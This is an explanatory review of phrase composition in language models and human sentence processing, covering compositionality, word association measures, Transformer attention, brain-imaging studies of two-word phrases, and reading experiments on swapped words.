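# How adjacent words combine into phrase meaning, in language models and in human sentence processing

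## What composition means, and how a Transformer could do it

In linguistics, composition means building a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way those parts join. For example, anyone who knows the words "tasty" and "apple" can understand "tasty apple", even if they have never seen the two words together, and the same is true of an unlimited number of other pairs. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one, also have to get from single words to phrases. Whether people and models do this in similar ways is an open question, and much of the answer depends on how much the order of neighbouring words matters.

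Even a phrase as small as "tasty apple" leaves several things to explain in a sentence such as "The girl ate the tasty apple." The first is why "tasty" goes with "apple" and not with "ate". Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), who use the same pair in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, attribute this to knowledge of words and of the world: "tasty" names a property, "apple" names an object, and properties apply to objects, whereas adjectives do not normally depend on verbs. The order in which words combine can also change the meaning. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* gives the example "old men and women". If "old" joins "men" first, the women may be any age, but if "men and women" join first, everybody is old. Finally, we need to explain how the words' meanings combine. A tasty apple is an apple, but a fake apple is not, so understanding an adjective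 and a noun cannot always mean finding things that fit both words.

### The principle and its missing function

Philosophers and linguists usually start from the principle of compositionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) presents it, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what the whole expression means. The mathematical version, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague, is short. Let F be a grammatical rule that joins two expressions a and b, and write m(a) for the meaning of a. The principle requires that there be some function G for which

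m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

whenever the rule applies.

The formula is weak because it requires only that "some" combining function exist and leaves open what that function does. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó imagines a language exactly like English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings. If English satisfies the formula, so does this language, since it contains no two sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts that differ in meaning. Yet nobody could work out from its words what "Elephants are grey" means there. This helps explain why some people, according to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, think the principle trivially true or even empirically empty. Others think it false, citing idioms among their evidence.

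The principle has consequences only once someone proposes a particular G. David Lewis favoured function application, in which one part's meaning is a function applied to the other's. The meaning of "tasty", for example, maps the meaning of "apple" to a narrower one. Paul Pietroski favours conjunction, on which a tasty apple is a thing that is tasty and is an apple. "Fake apple" fits Lewis's account better, at least on the surface, because a fake apple is not an apple.

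For a language model, the meanings are vectors, or lists of numbers, and G would be an operation on them. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, find the usual wording of the principle underspecified and adopt a stricter test, local composition, which requires that a phrase's vector be derivable from the vectors of its immediate parts. They contrast "I own cats and dogs", which is locally compositional, with "It's raining cats and dogs", which is not. Under local composition, if "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same, then "Book thieves steal" and "Biblioklepts steal" must also mean the same. A weaker, global version lets the inner structure of "book thieves" affect the meaning of the whole sentence.

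### Constituents and dependencies

Sentence structure can be written in two notations. One uses constituents, which are groups of words that each form one unit in the grammar of a sentence. In "The girl ate the tasty apple", "the tasty apple" is a constituent. A pronoun can replace it ("The girl ate it"), and a speaker can move it to the front ("The tasty apple, the girl ate"). "Ate the" fails both tests. Linguists treat such tests as evidence rather than proof, because how much they show depends on which grammatical theory one assumes.

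A dependency is a link between two words, one of which modifies or completes the other. The example sentence has five. Each "the" depends on its noun, "tasty" depends on "apple", and "girl" and "apple" depend on "ate" as its subject and object. Three of these five links join adjacent words, and such links are common in real text too. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that linking every word to the next one recovered 49% of the true dependencies in 1,700 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. On a set of translated sentences in ten languages, the same method recovered between 42% (English and German) and 58% (Korean). A reader who combined only adjacent words would therefore get about half the links right without using any grammar.

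### Two accounts of a swapped pair

Most readers of "The girl ate the apple tasty" will understand that the apple was tasty, even though the last two words are in the wrong order. There are two broad explanations of how they do this.

On the view this report calls syntax-driven composition, readers combine words according to a grammatical analysis. English normally puts the adjective before its noun, so the swapped version is hard to analyze. The reader must restore a legal order, or something close to it, before combining the words. In *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view that includes error correction. Their version implies that readers can still compose the phrase after a swap if they can repair the order, but that composition gets worse as repair gets harder. Repair should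 also take effort. Mollica and colleagues point out that if the brain's language areas do this extra work, their activity might rise after a few swaps and fall after many.

Syntax-independent composition is the view that nearby words can combine by what they mean, without a grammatical analysis. If "tasty apple" becomes "apple tasty", the words are still next to each other and there is still only one sensible way to combine them. On this view, composition should fail only when words that belong together end up far apart. Mollica and colleagues lean this way. In linguistic theory, they side with a position sometimes called autonomous semantics, in which meaning has its own rules for combining words, against the mainstream position that syntax determines the meaning of a phrase.

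A single swap is therefore a poor test, since both accounts predict that the meaning survives. Their predictions differ more clearly for a backward sentence, where adjacent words stay adjacent but the order is hard to repair, and for grammatical nonsense, where the structure is easy to analyse but the words don't make sense together. Brain-imaging experiments on scrambled and backward sentences make use of this difference.

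Word order is only one part of syntax. After the swap, "tasty" is still an adjective and "apple" is still a noun. Many languages, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, rely less on order and more on prefixes and endings to show each word's role. Mollica and colleagues allow word classes and endings to guide composition, and deny only that it needs a legal word order. Parrish and Pylkkänen take an intermediate position in *Conceptual Combination in the LATL With and Without Syntactic Composition*. They conclude from activity near the front of the left temporal lobe (the left anterior temporal lobe, or LATL) that local syntax strengthens the combining of concepts but is not required for it.

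### Measuring which words go together

To test the syntax-independent account, researchers need a number for how strongly two words are associated. The usual choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x; y) = log ( p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) )

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of the single words, and p(x, y) is the probability of the pair. As an invented example, suppose "tasty" has a probability of 0.0001, "apple" 0.0002, and the pair 0.0000004. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0002 = 0.00000002. Its actual probability in this example is 20 times that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less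 often.

Measured values can be much larger. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, which used a corpus of 227 million words, mostly news, reports 11.12 bits (using base-2 logarithms) for "Northern" and "Ireland", meaning the pair occurs more than 2,000 times as often as expected by chance. Pairs with high PMI also tend to be related in meaning. For example, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites the early finding by Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks that "drink" scores high with "coffee" as its object.

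In ordinary text, PMI is high between words a few places apart and drops as the distance grows. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated mutual information, the average PMI over all pairs of tokens at each distance, in Wikipedia and in books from before 1919. It falls roughly as a power of the distance, so each doubling of the distance divides it by about the same factor, and the decline is steep at first and then very gradual. They also warn against drawing too much from pairs, because the information shared by adjacent blocks of text keeps growing as the blocks get longer.

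*Looking forward* (2025) sets out one explanation for why associated words sit close together, based on memory. A word helps a listener predict its partner, but this help fades as other words intervene. Another explanation is that speakers retrieve familiar combinations whole and so produce them as one chunk. In either case, a reader who combined nearby, strongly associated words would often be right.

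Words with high PMI are often grammatically linked, but PMI is not the same as grammar. Hoover and colleagues also built, for each sentence, the tree of links with the highest total PMI. With PMI from static word vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence, 39% of the links matched true dependencies. With estimates from Transformer language models that took the whole sentence into account, between 38% and 48% matched. Random trees scored 22%, so PMI does reflect some grammatical structure. However, linking each word to the next scored 49%, and none of the PMI methods beat that.

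### Inside a Transformer

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a kind of neural network. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the network assigns every token a starting vector. Someya, Svete and colleagues trained a small Transformer in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025). Each of its vectors has 768 numbers and passes through four layers. Large models have far longer vectors and far more layers.

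A Transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the vector at "apple" is the starting vector for "apple" plus everything the layers have added, and the model's prediction comes from this sum.

Each layer makes two kinds of addition. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. In "the tasty apple", the network multiplies the query at "apple" with the key at every position it may draw on and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key. It turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scores are 2 for "tasty" and 0 for both "the"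 and "apple" itself. The weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and most of what attention adds at "apple" comes from "tasty".

The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. A natural way for a Transformer to compose a phrase would therefore be in two steps. Attention could bring "tasty" to the position of "apple", and the MLP could then turn the mixture into something more than the sum of the two words. "Fake apple" seems to need that second step. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models work this way.

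Many models, including the GPT family, also have a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Such a model can combine the words in "tasty apple" only at the position of "apple" or later. If the order were reversed, the earliest possible position would be that of "tasty". Models like BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, have no such mask, so each position can use information from both sides.

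### Where a preference for neighbours could come from

The attention formula has no term for distance. If "tasty" stood forty tokens earlier with the same key, its score at "apple" would be the same. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) includes a proof that, without position information, token order doesn't affect the vector attention computes for each token. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be a matrix that shuffles rows. Shuffling the input turns the queries, keys and values Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV. The table of scores QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ, which has the same numbers in rearranged rows and columns. The scores are turned into weights row by row, so the weights are rearranged in the same way. When the weights multiply PV, the inner Pᵀ and P cancel, and the output is P times the old output. The MLP treats every position alike, so it preserves this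 result. With no mask and no position signal, then, "tasty apple" and "apple tasty" give the same two vectors in the opposite order.

A causal mask breaks this symmetry because a later token can draw on more positions than an earlier one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that this is why researchers have been able to train causal Transformers with no explicit position signal. But the mask does not by itself favour neighbouring tokens. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), in deep networks it favours the beginning of the text, because each successive layer draws on the early tokens again.

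So a preference for neighbours has to come from elsewhere. One source is position encoding, the standard way of telling the network where each token is. In the additive form, the network adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, and neighbouring positions get similar vectors. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that this makes locality easy for attention to capture. The rotary form rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Some designs also reduce the score as distance grows. Another source is the training data. If nearby words are the most informative, training rewards attention that gives them weight. Engineers can also add parts that mix neighbouring tokens directly.

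An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Researchers commonly look for one by comparing how well a model learns different material, which they measure with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. PMI is a word's surprisal on its own minus its surprisal given the neighbouring word. In the invented example, "apple" has a surprisal of about 8.5 in natural-log units on its own and about 5.5 given "tasty", so the PMI is 3.0.

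Someya and colleagues used average surprisal to test whether ordinary Transformers learn a language more easily when the last few words predict the next one well. They reordered a newspaper corpus of about 200,000 sentences in many reversible ways. Because the reorderings are reversible, they keep the corpus's total uncertainty the same but change its local uncertainty, which is what remains after seeing only the few preceding words. Local uncertainty, measured with three words of context, accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well the Transformer predicted held-out text.

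Reordering English also breaks up its phrases, so we cannot tell from the newspaper result alone whether the networks favour local predictability or phrase structure. The same networks also learned artificial languages generated by random finite-state machines, which have nothing like English phrases, and again did worse where local uncertainty was higher. The evidence is correlational, and Someya and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism. Still, the results suggest that a Transformer can favour local regularities without an extra component to mix neighbouring tokens, even though its attention can reach every earlier token.

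## Two-word phrases in the brain

Composition is hard to isolate in a full sentence, because readers are also working out who did what, holding words in memory and guessing what comes next. In *Simple Composition*, Bemis and Pylkkänen (2011) therefore used two-word phrases. They compared the brain's response to "boat" after "red" with its response to "boat" alone.

### The "red boat" experiment

Participants read the same noun after a colour adjective ("red boat"), after an unpronounceable string of consonants ("xkq boat"), and after another noun in a list ("cup, boat"). A coloured drawing followed each trial. In the composition task, participants judged whether the drawing matched everything they had read, so "red boat" required a drawing of a red boat. In a separate list task, the drawing had to match either noun, so participants had no reason to combine the two into a single meaning, such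 as a boat for carrying cups. Each task had its own consonant-string trials for comparison.

Bemis and Pylkkänen recorded the brain activity of 25 native English speakers with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce around the head. MEG tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it less precisely than a brain scanner does. They analysed data from 20 participants, excluding five whose recordings lacked the usual early visual response. The analysis covered the half second after the noun appeared.

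"Red boat" produced extra activity in the left anterior temporal lobe (LATL) between 184 and 255 milliseconds after the noun appeared, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, between 331 and 480 milliseconds. Estimated LATL activity averaged 3.87 nanoampere-metres for "red boat" and 2.85 for "xkq boat" in the same task. In the list task it was about 3.3, whether participants had seen one noun or two. The two areas traditionally associated with language, Broca's area in the left frontal lobe and Wernicke's area towards the back of the left temporal lobe, showed no such effect.

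The list task rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that two words produce more activity than one. Effort is also an unlikely explanation, since participants answered fastest after "red boat" (a mean of 609 milliseconds, compared with 658 after "xkq boat" and 762 after "cup, boat"). However, within the composition task alone, the difference in LATL activity between "red boat" and "xkq boat" fell just short of significance (p = 0.071). The consonant-string trials also produced less activity in the composition task than in the list task (2.85 compared with 3.31), even though they looked the same in both. Part of the difference between "red boat" and "xkq boat" may therefore come from the task.

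Bemis and Pylkkänen suggested that the LATL builds the grammatical phrase and the prefrontal area then builds its meaning. Their design couldn't test this, because "red boat" is both a grammatical phrase and a combined concept. In *The neural basis of combinatory syntax and semantics*, Pylkkänen (2019) later concluded that both regions appear to compute meaning, not syntactic structure. Some of the evidence comes from phrases that look alike but combine different kinds of concept. In *The LATL as locus of composition*, Westerlund, Kastner and colleagues (2015) cite earlier findings that the LATL response depends on how specific the concepts are, and that it appears when people say "blue cups" but not "two cups". They add that patients with a shrunken LATL don't have profound problems with grammar.

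### Other phrases and other orders

Westerlund and colleagues then tested whether the effect occurs only when an adjective is followed by a noun. They analysed data from 18 English speakers, who read six types of phrase, including "eats meat", "in Italy", "never jogged" and "very soft", and 23 Arabic speakers, who read three types. In one of the Arabic types, the adjective followed the noun, as it normally does in that language, as in "boat red". The control was again the same word after a consonant string.

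In both languages, phrases produced more activity in the left temporal lobe than the controls did, and the difference did not vary significantly with the type of phrase. When each type was tested separately, English phrases like "eats meat", where the second word completes the first, showed a significant effect, but phrases with a modifier, like "black sweater", did not (p = 0.4). In Arabic, only noun–adjective phrases showed a significant effect. The remaining types reached significance only in smaller regions, which the researchers had chosen because another type of phrase showed its effect there.

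They also left out the list condition, relying on earlier experiments to show that a second word makes no difference by itself. This is a weakness because the English effect began 35 milliseconds after the target word appeared, whereas the first visual response to a word in Bemis and Pylkkänen's recordings came at about 100 milliseconds. The start of the English effect probably reflects the preceding word, which was a real word in one condition and nonsense in the other.

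"Boat red" is the correct order in Arabic, so this study shows that the effect isn't tied to one particular order, but not whether it survives an incorrect one. Bemis and Pylkkänen had tested that two years earlier in *Flexible Composition*, using phrases like "red cup" and their reversals. In one task, participants judged a single coloured shape, which required them to combine the words. In the other, they saw a colourless shape and a blob of colour, and could check each word separately. According to the summary by Călinescu, Ramchand and Baggio (2023) in *How (not) to look for meaning composition in the brain*, the LATL responded to the normal order in both tasks, but to the reversed order only when the task required combining the words.

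This two-word experiment is the most relevant to swapped words. It suggests that people can compose a reversed pair but don't do so automatically, whereas they seem to compose "red boat" automatically. The result is consistent with both accounts of swapped words, because we would expect more activity in the LATL whether a task that calls for combining leads readers to join the words by meaning or gives them a reason to restore the order first.

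Parrish and Pylkkänen used grammatical sentences to compare "this herbal tea" with "these herbal tea drinkers", where "these" shows that the phrase can't end at "tea". According to Călinescu and colleagues, the LATL could combine the words before the phrase was grammatically complete. This is some evidence that the brain can combine words before it finishes analysing the grammar. But "herbal tea" is a unit within "herbal tea drinkers" too, so a reader who analysed the grammar word by word could also have combined the two words at "tea".

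### Objections and failed replications

Călinescu and colleagues argue that no current design properly isolates composition. Subtracting a control condition works only if the control stops people from composing, and people try to make sense of almost anything. A participant might turn "cup, boat" into a compound despite the instructions. A consonant string might instead make the participant pay less attention to the next word. And since an adjective, a noun and a nonsense string bring different things to mind, the brain may be in a different state when "boat" appears, even without composition.

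They also question what the LATL response means. In formal semantics, the same rule combines an adjective with a noun whether the noun is general or specific. The LATL responds differently to the two kinds of noun, which is one reason Pylkkänen and others now describe the process there as conceptual combination, or building a richer concept from two simpler ones. On that description, the "red boat" effect provides little evidence about composition in the strict sense, where syntax determines how meanings join. Even so, Călinescu and colleagues rate two-word phrases as the best balanced of the seven kinds of design they compare, which include word lists, scrambled sentences and sentences made of invented words.

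Westerlund and colleagues had already conceded that almost any two real words invite combination, which they gave as their reason for using consonant strings. That addresses the worry about compounds but not the one about attention. A better solution is to keep both words the same and change the sentence around them. Flick and Pylkkänen did this in 2020 with "trails wide", as Călinescu and colleagues report. The words appeared in "There are many trails wide enough for a bear", where "wide" modifies the noun, and in "Are many trails wide?", where it is the predicate. The difference in structure affected activity in the back of the left temporal lobe at about 200 milliseconds, while the LATL responded to how well the adjective and noun fitted in meaning. This supports Pylkkänen's interpretation of the LATL, but readers have to compose in both sentences, so the comparison can't show what composition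 adds.

Replication results are mixed. Westerlund and colleagues list successful replications with spoken phrases and with phrases that participants produced themselves. According to Călinescu and colleagues, the MEG study *Semantic and syntactic composition of minimal adjective-noun phrases in Dutch* (Kochari, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) failed to replicate the LATL effect. Using EEG, Fló and colleagues (2020) no longer saw a composition effect once they removed the task manipulation.

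In *Minimal phrase composition revealed by intracranial recordings*, Murphy and colleagues (2022) used electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, who listened to phrases such as "red boat" and to pairs in which one word was invented. Their results point to a different region for composition, the posterior superior temporal sulcus (a groove towards the back of the temporal lobe). Călinescu and colleagues seem right to conclude that nobody has yet found a brain response to composition that holds up across designs and methods.

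### From two words to twelve

Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene reasoned that a reader builds a larger structure when combining more words, and that a larger structure takes more neural activity. They tested this in 2011 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and is much slower than MEG but better at showing where activity occurs. French speakers read strings of 12 words, one word at a time. Each string was a single sentence, a series of equal pieces of six, four, three or two words, or 12 unconnected words. In the main conditions every piece was a constituent, such as "easily confused".

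To separate grammar from meaning, they also used strings that replaced the content words with invented ones but kept the grammatical words and endings. Such material is called Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. In an English version, "higher and higher prices" becomes "hisker and hisker cleeces". A region that builds only grammatical structure should respond to longer pieces in the same way whether or not the content words are real, while a region that builds only meaning should respond to length only when they are real.

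Pallier and his co-authors reported that activity in the left inferior frontal and posterior temporal areas rose with phrase length equally for real words and Jabberwocky. Activity in the anterior temporal lobe and in an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet rose only for real words. Other researchers have often cited this as evidence that the brain has separate areas for syntax and meaning.

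*Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in English. The original study had given real words and Jabberwocky to different groups of people, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison. It had also averaged across brains as if everyone's language areas were in exactly the same place. Shain and colleagues gave both kinds of material to the same 40 people, after locating each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords. Two further experiments, with 15 and 20 participants, used only real words.

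Longer pieces again produced more activity, in every language region and in all three experiments. The division of labour between syntax and meaning mostly disappeared. Every region responded to whether the words were real. In the inferior frontal areas, which supposedly handle only syntax, activity rose more steeply with length for real words than for Jabberwocky. Activity also rose clearly with length for Jabberwocky in the anterior temporal area, which supposedly handles only meaning.

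Two of the original findings held up. In the posterior temporal area, activity rose with length at the same rate for both kinds of material, although real words produced more activity overall. This fits the "trails wide" experiment, which also linked the back of the temporal lobe to structure. In the angular gyrus, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, length affected activity only with real words. But Shain and colleagues doubt that this area belongs to the language network, partly because it responds at least as strongly to pictures of events as to sentences.

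The Jabberwocky results are hard to explain with the simplest version of syntax-independent composition, in which readers rely only on word meanings and associations. "Hisker" and "cleeces" have no meanings to match and no history of occurring together, so such readers would have little to combine. Yet activity still rose with length, even in the anterior temporal lobe, which Pylkkänen associates with meaning. The grammatical words and endings must contribute something, which Mollica and colleagues' version of the view already allows for. Shain and colleagues also point out that Jabberwocky carries some meaning, since the ending of "cleeces" shows that there is more than one of them.

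### Pieces that are not phrases

Pallier and colleagues had also claimed that the effect of length depends on whether the words form complete constituents. They based this on strings made of pieces such as "over the floodlit", which is coherent but lacks the noun that would complete it. Shain and colleagues included the same kind of condition, but found that going from three-word to four-word pieces raised activity at least as much for incomplete phrases as for complete ones, everywhere except in the angular gyrus.

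A difference of one word is a narrow basis for a conclusion, but the third experiment covered a much wider range. It used strings of 24 or 30 words, built from pieces of natural text one to 12 words long. About 86% of the pieces were not constituents. The effect of length still did not differ significantly from that in the other two experiments.

So the language areas seem to respond to how long a stretch of text stays coherent, whether or not it forms a complete phrase. This counts against the idea that the extra activity comes from assembling finished constituents. It is weaker evidence against a role for grammar in general, because the words in "over the floodlit" are in a grammatical order and a reader can start analysing them before the noun arrives. All the pieces kept their original word order, so the experiment doesn't show how these areas would respond to "the over floodlit".

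Composition may also explain less of the effect than it appears to. Shain and colleagues suggest that the language network may fully engage with a text only after several connected words. Short pieces would then produce less activity because they are less recognisable as language, rather than because there is less to combine. They regard the two explanations as compatible, since a text could be recognisable as language because its neighbouring words can be combined.

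### Which operation combines the words?

More activity for a phrase may tell us where or when composition happens, but not how the brain gets from two meanings to one. Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, took up this question by reanalysing fMRI data from four studies, with 85 participants in total. The participants had read pairs such as "ski jacket", most of them made of two nouns. The researchers represented each word by a vector of 400 numbers learned from a large collection of text, and combined the vectors in three ways. With w₁ and w₂ for the two words, these were:

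- Addition: w₁ + w₂
- Multiplication: w₁ ⊙ w₂, where each number in one vector multiplies the corresponding number in the other
- A trained model called CAOSS: Mw₁ + Hw₂, where M and H are matrices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" is (3, 1) and "house" is (0, 2). Addition gives (3, 3) and multiplication gives (0, 2). The 3 in "dog" disappears from the product because "house" has a 0 in that position, so the researchers describe multiplication as an intersection of features. They treated addition as a baseline, since the brain might have both meanings active at once without combining them. CAOSS is the only one of the three that takes word order into account. Its matrix M turns the first word into a modifier and H turns the second into the thing modified, so "dog house" and "house dog" get different vectors. The researchers fitted the matrices to 4,429 existing compounds.

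They then calculated how much each pair of phrases differed in a model and in the pattern of activity the phrases produced in a brain region. If the two sets of differences correlate, the model captures something about how the region represents phrases. The analysis also accounted for similarities in spelling, word frequency and concreteness.

From earlier work, Ciapparelli and colleagues expected multiplication to fit the LATL and CAOSS to fit the angular gyrus. Multiplication instead fit BA45, part of Broca's area. They also found signs of composition in the middle of the left superior temporal sulcus. The left angular gyrus represented meaning but showed no sign of combining it. The BA45 result held even in a study where participants only had to notice whether a word had appeared in the same position in the previous phrase, which they could do without thinking about meaning.

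Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the "red boat" experiment, which found an effect in the LATL and none in Broca's area. Bemis and Pylkkänen compared amounts of activity, and two phrases can produce different patterns with the same total. The LATL effect also lasted only about 70 milliseconds, which fMRI could easily miss.

Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so we would expect the fit in BA45 if that region combines neighbouring words regardless of their order. Some other process must keep track of order, since people can tell a dog house from a house dog. Two of the four studies included reversed pairs such as "jacket ski". This is an odd name for a ski, but it contains no error for a reader to repair, because English grammar allows any noun to modify another.

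## Swapped words and misleading neighbours in reading

"Jacket ski" is odd but grammatical English. Swapping two neighbouring words in a full sentence, however, usually produces an error, and psychologists can measure whether readers notice it. Readers often miss it, which suggests that the order of neighbouring words matters less to them than whether the whole sentence makes sense. Other experiments have found readers making almost the opposite mistake, joining neighbouring words into a phrase that the rest of the sentence rules out.

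### Swaps that readers overlook

Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018), in *You That Read Wrong Again!*, showed French speakers five words at once and asked them to decide, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether the words formed a correct sentence. Half of the sequences did. In the rest, the researchers had swapped the third and fourth words of either a correct sentence or one that was already wrong. In their English examples, "The white cat was big" became "The white was cat big", and "The white cat was slowly" became "The white was cat slowly". Swapping two words repairs the first sequence, but no swap repairs the second. Across the whole set, both types contained the same words and became ungrammatical at the same point.

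People took longer over the repairable sequences and made more mistakes on them, both in the laboratory (57 participants) and online (94 participants). The odds of wrongly accepting a repairable sequence were about 6.4 times the odds for a control sequence in the laboratory, and about 5.9 times online. Readers still caught most of the swaps, since laboratory participants were right on about 90% of all trials.

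The size of the effect depends on which words are swapped. It was larger when at least one of them was a grammatical word such as "the" or "was", although only 17 of the 80 swaps were of this kind and the researchers had not planned the comparison. *Word order effects in sentence reading* (Atanasov, Liversedge and Degno, 2025) also cites an experiment by Snell and Grainger in which people overlooked the error in "The can man run" more often than in "Run man can the", where the first and last words are swapped.

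To explain their result, Mirault and colleagues propose that readers identify several words at the same time and register their positions only loosely. Readers then quickly build a rough grammatical outline of the sentence and use it to place each word where it fits. Syntax has a large role in this account, but a reader who ignored order and combined words by meaning would probably make the same mistakes, because "white", "cat" and "big" go together and "slowly" has nothing to modify. Part of the effect may also arise simply because the control sequences give readers more errors to notice. "The white was cat slowly" contains two errors, while "The white was cat big" contains only one.

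### Do readers have to see both words at once?

Most later experiments have addressed the narrower question of whether the effect shows that people read words in parallel. Computer models of eye movements differ on this. In OB1-Reader, which Snell and colleagues designed partly to explain overlooked swaps, readers identify several words at once, whereas in E-Z Reader they identify one word at a time, in order. If readers overlook a swap because they saw both words together and confused their positions, the effect should vanish when the words appear one at a time.

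The transposed-word effect is smaller, but still present, when words appear one at a time. *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing* (Huang and Staub, 2022) describes a Chinese study by Liu and colleagues that displayed each word for a quarter of a second. Participants accepted 11% of the sentences with a swap and 3% of the control sequences. When all the words appeared together, they accepted 31% and 7%.

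Huang and Staub found the same pattern in English, with sentences such as "They hardly her text or call her". Participants might have noticed the swap but then, while waiting for the sentence to end, rebuilt it in memory in the correct order. To test this, a second experiment let 51 participants reject a sentence at any moment. They made 80% of their rejections no later than a quarter of a second after the last word disappeared, yet they still missed roughly 10% of the swaps. The researchers had scrambled five of the seven words in each control sentence, which made the controls easy to reject, so the gap between swaps and controls probably overstates the effect. However, *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* used closely matched controls like those of Mirault and colleagues and also found more errors on sentences with a swap when words appeared one at a time.

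Showing words one at a time mostly removes the delay caused by swapped words. Wen and Grainger (2025), in *The transposed-word effect under serial presentation revisited*, found more errors but no reliable slowing in a preregistered experiment. When they pooled the available studies, they found a small slowing, weaker than with ordinary text. Snell and Melo (2024), in *Do Love You Me?*, argue that the stronger effect in ordinary text is evidence of some parallel reading. But Huang and Staub (2022) had already pointed out that a serial reader can preview the next word while still fitting the current one into the sentence, which would leave both words waiting to be placed at once.

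Listeners cannot preview the next word, but Wen and co-authors report that they still show the swapped-word effect in both errors and response times. Seeing two words together can't be the whole cause, then, though it may make a swap easier to overlook.

In Huang and Staub (2021), *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*, readers' eye movements showed no disruption on trials where they missed the swap, and no sign that they had noticed an error and then corrected it. Huang and Staub concluded that readers sometimes delay fitting a word into the sentence, and that a rapid, unconscious inference then works out the order of the words not yet fitted in. If so, repairing a single swap disrupts reading too little to measure. However, the result would look the same if readers had never used the word order on those trials.

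Readers can use word order. In an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues with 40 participants, swapped words disrupted reading considerably overall, but only once the reader's eyes had reached the first of them. Readers who understand a sentence with swapped words don't necessarily find it acceptable. Ten other people rated how likely they would be to hear each sentence in conversation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Correct sentences such as "Today Paul would prove himself" averaged 5.54, while versions like "Today Paul prove would himself" averaged 1.35, hardly better than sentences with an ungrammatical last word (1.18).

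### Phrases that the sentence rules out

"The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team" is grammatical but hard to read. It means that the coach smiled at a player to whom the opposing team had tossed a frisbee. The difficulty may come from "the player tossed a frisbee", which would be a complete sentence by itself, with the player doing the tossing. The grammar doesn't allow that reading here, because "the player" is already the object of "smiled at".

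Ordinary garden-path sentences, such as "The cop arrested by the detective was chagrined", mislead readers in a different way. At first, a reader may reasonably guess that the cop arrested somebody, but "by" then shows that the guess was wrong. In the coach sentence, the wrong reading conflicts with words the reader has already seen. If it interferes anyway, readers must sometimes combine neighbouring words without regard to the sentence so far. Psychologists call this interference a local coherence effect.

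Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson (2004), in *Effects of merely local syntactic coherence on sentence processing*, tested for this effect by having people read one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each word and hide the one before. They compared "tossed" with "thrown", which cannot be a simple past tense and so doesn't allow the wrong reading. They also included versions with "who was" before the verb, which make the structure clear. Among 40 participants, leaving out "who was" slowed reading more with "tossed" than with "thrown", by 73 milliseconds at the verb and by an average of 50 milliseconds per word over the verb and the next three words. Participants took about 412 milliseconds per word overall, so the extra delay is substantial.

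"Tossed" and "thrown" might differ in other ways, so a second experiment kept the verb the same and changed the noun before it. Participants read "The bandit worried about the prisoner transported the whole way by the capricious guards", or the same sentence with "gold" in place of "prisoner". Both nouns allow the same wrong structure, but a prisoner can transport things and gold can't. Leaving out "who was" or "that was" slowed reading more with "prisoner" than with "gold", by 46 milliseconds per word.

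Some readers may have believed the wrong reading. In a follow-up with shortened sentences, 90% answered yes to "Was the prisoner transported?" when "who was" was missing, compared with 96% when it was there. For "Did the prisoner transport something?", 27% answered yes without "who was" and 18% with it, although that difference was not significant by itself.

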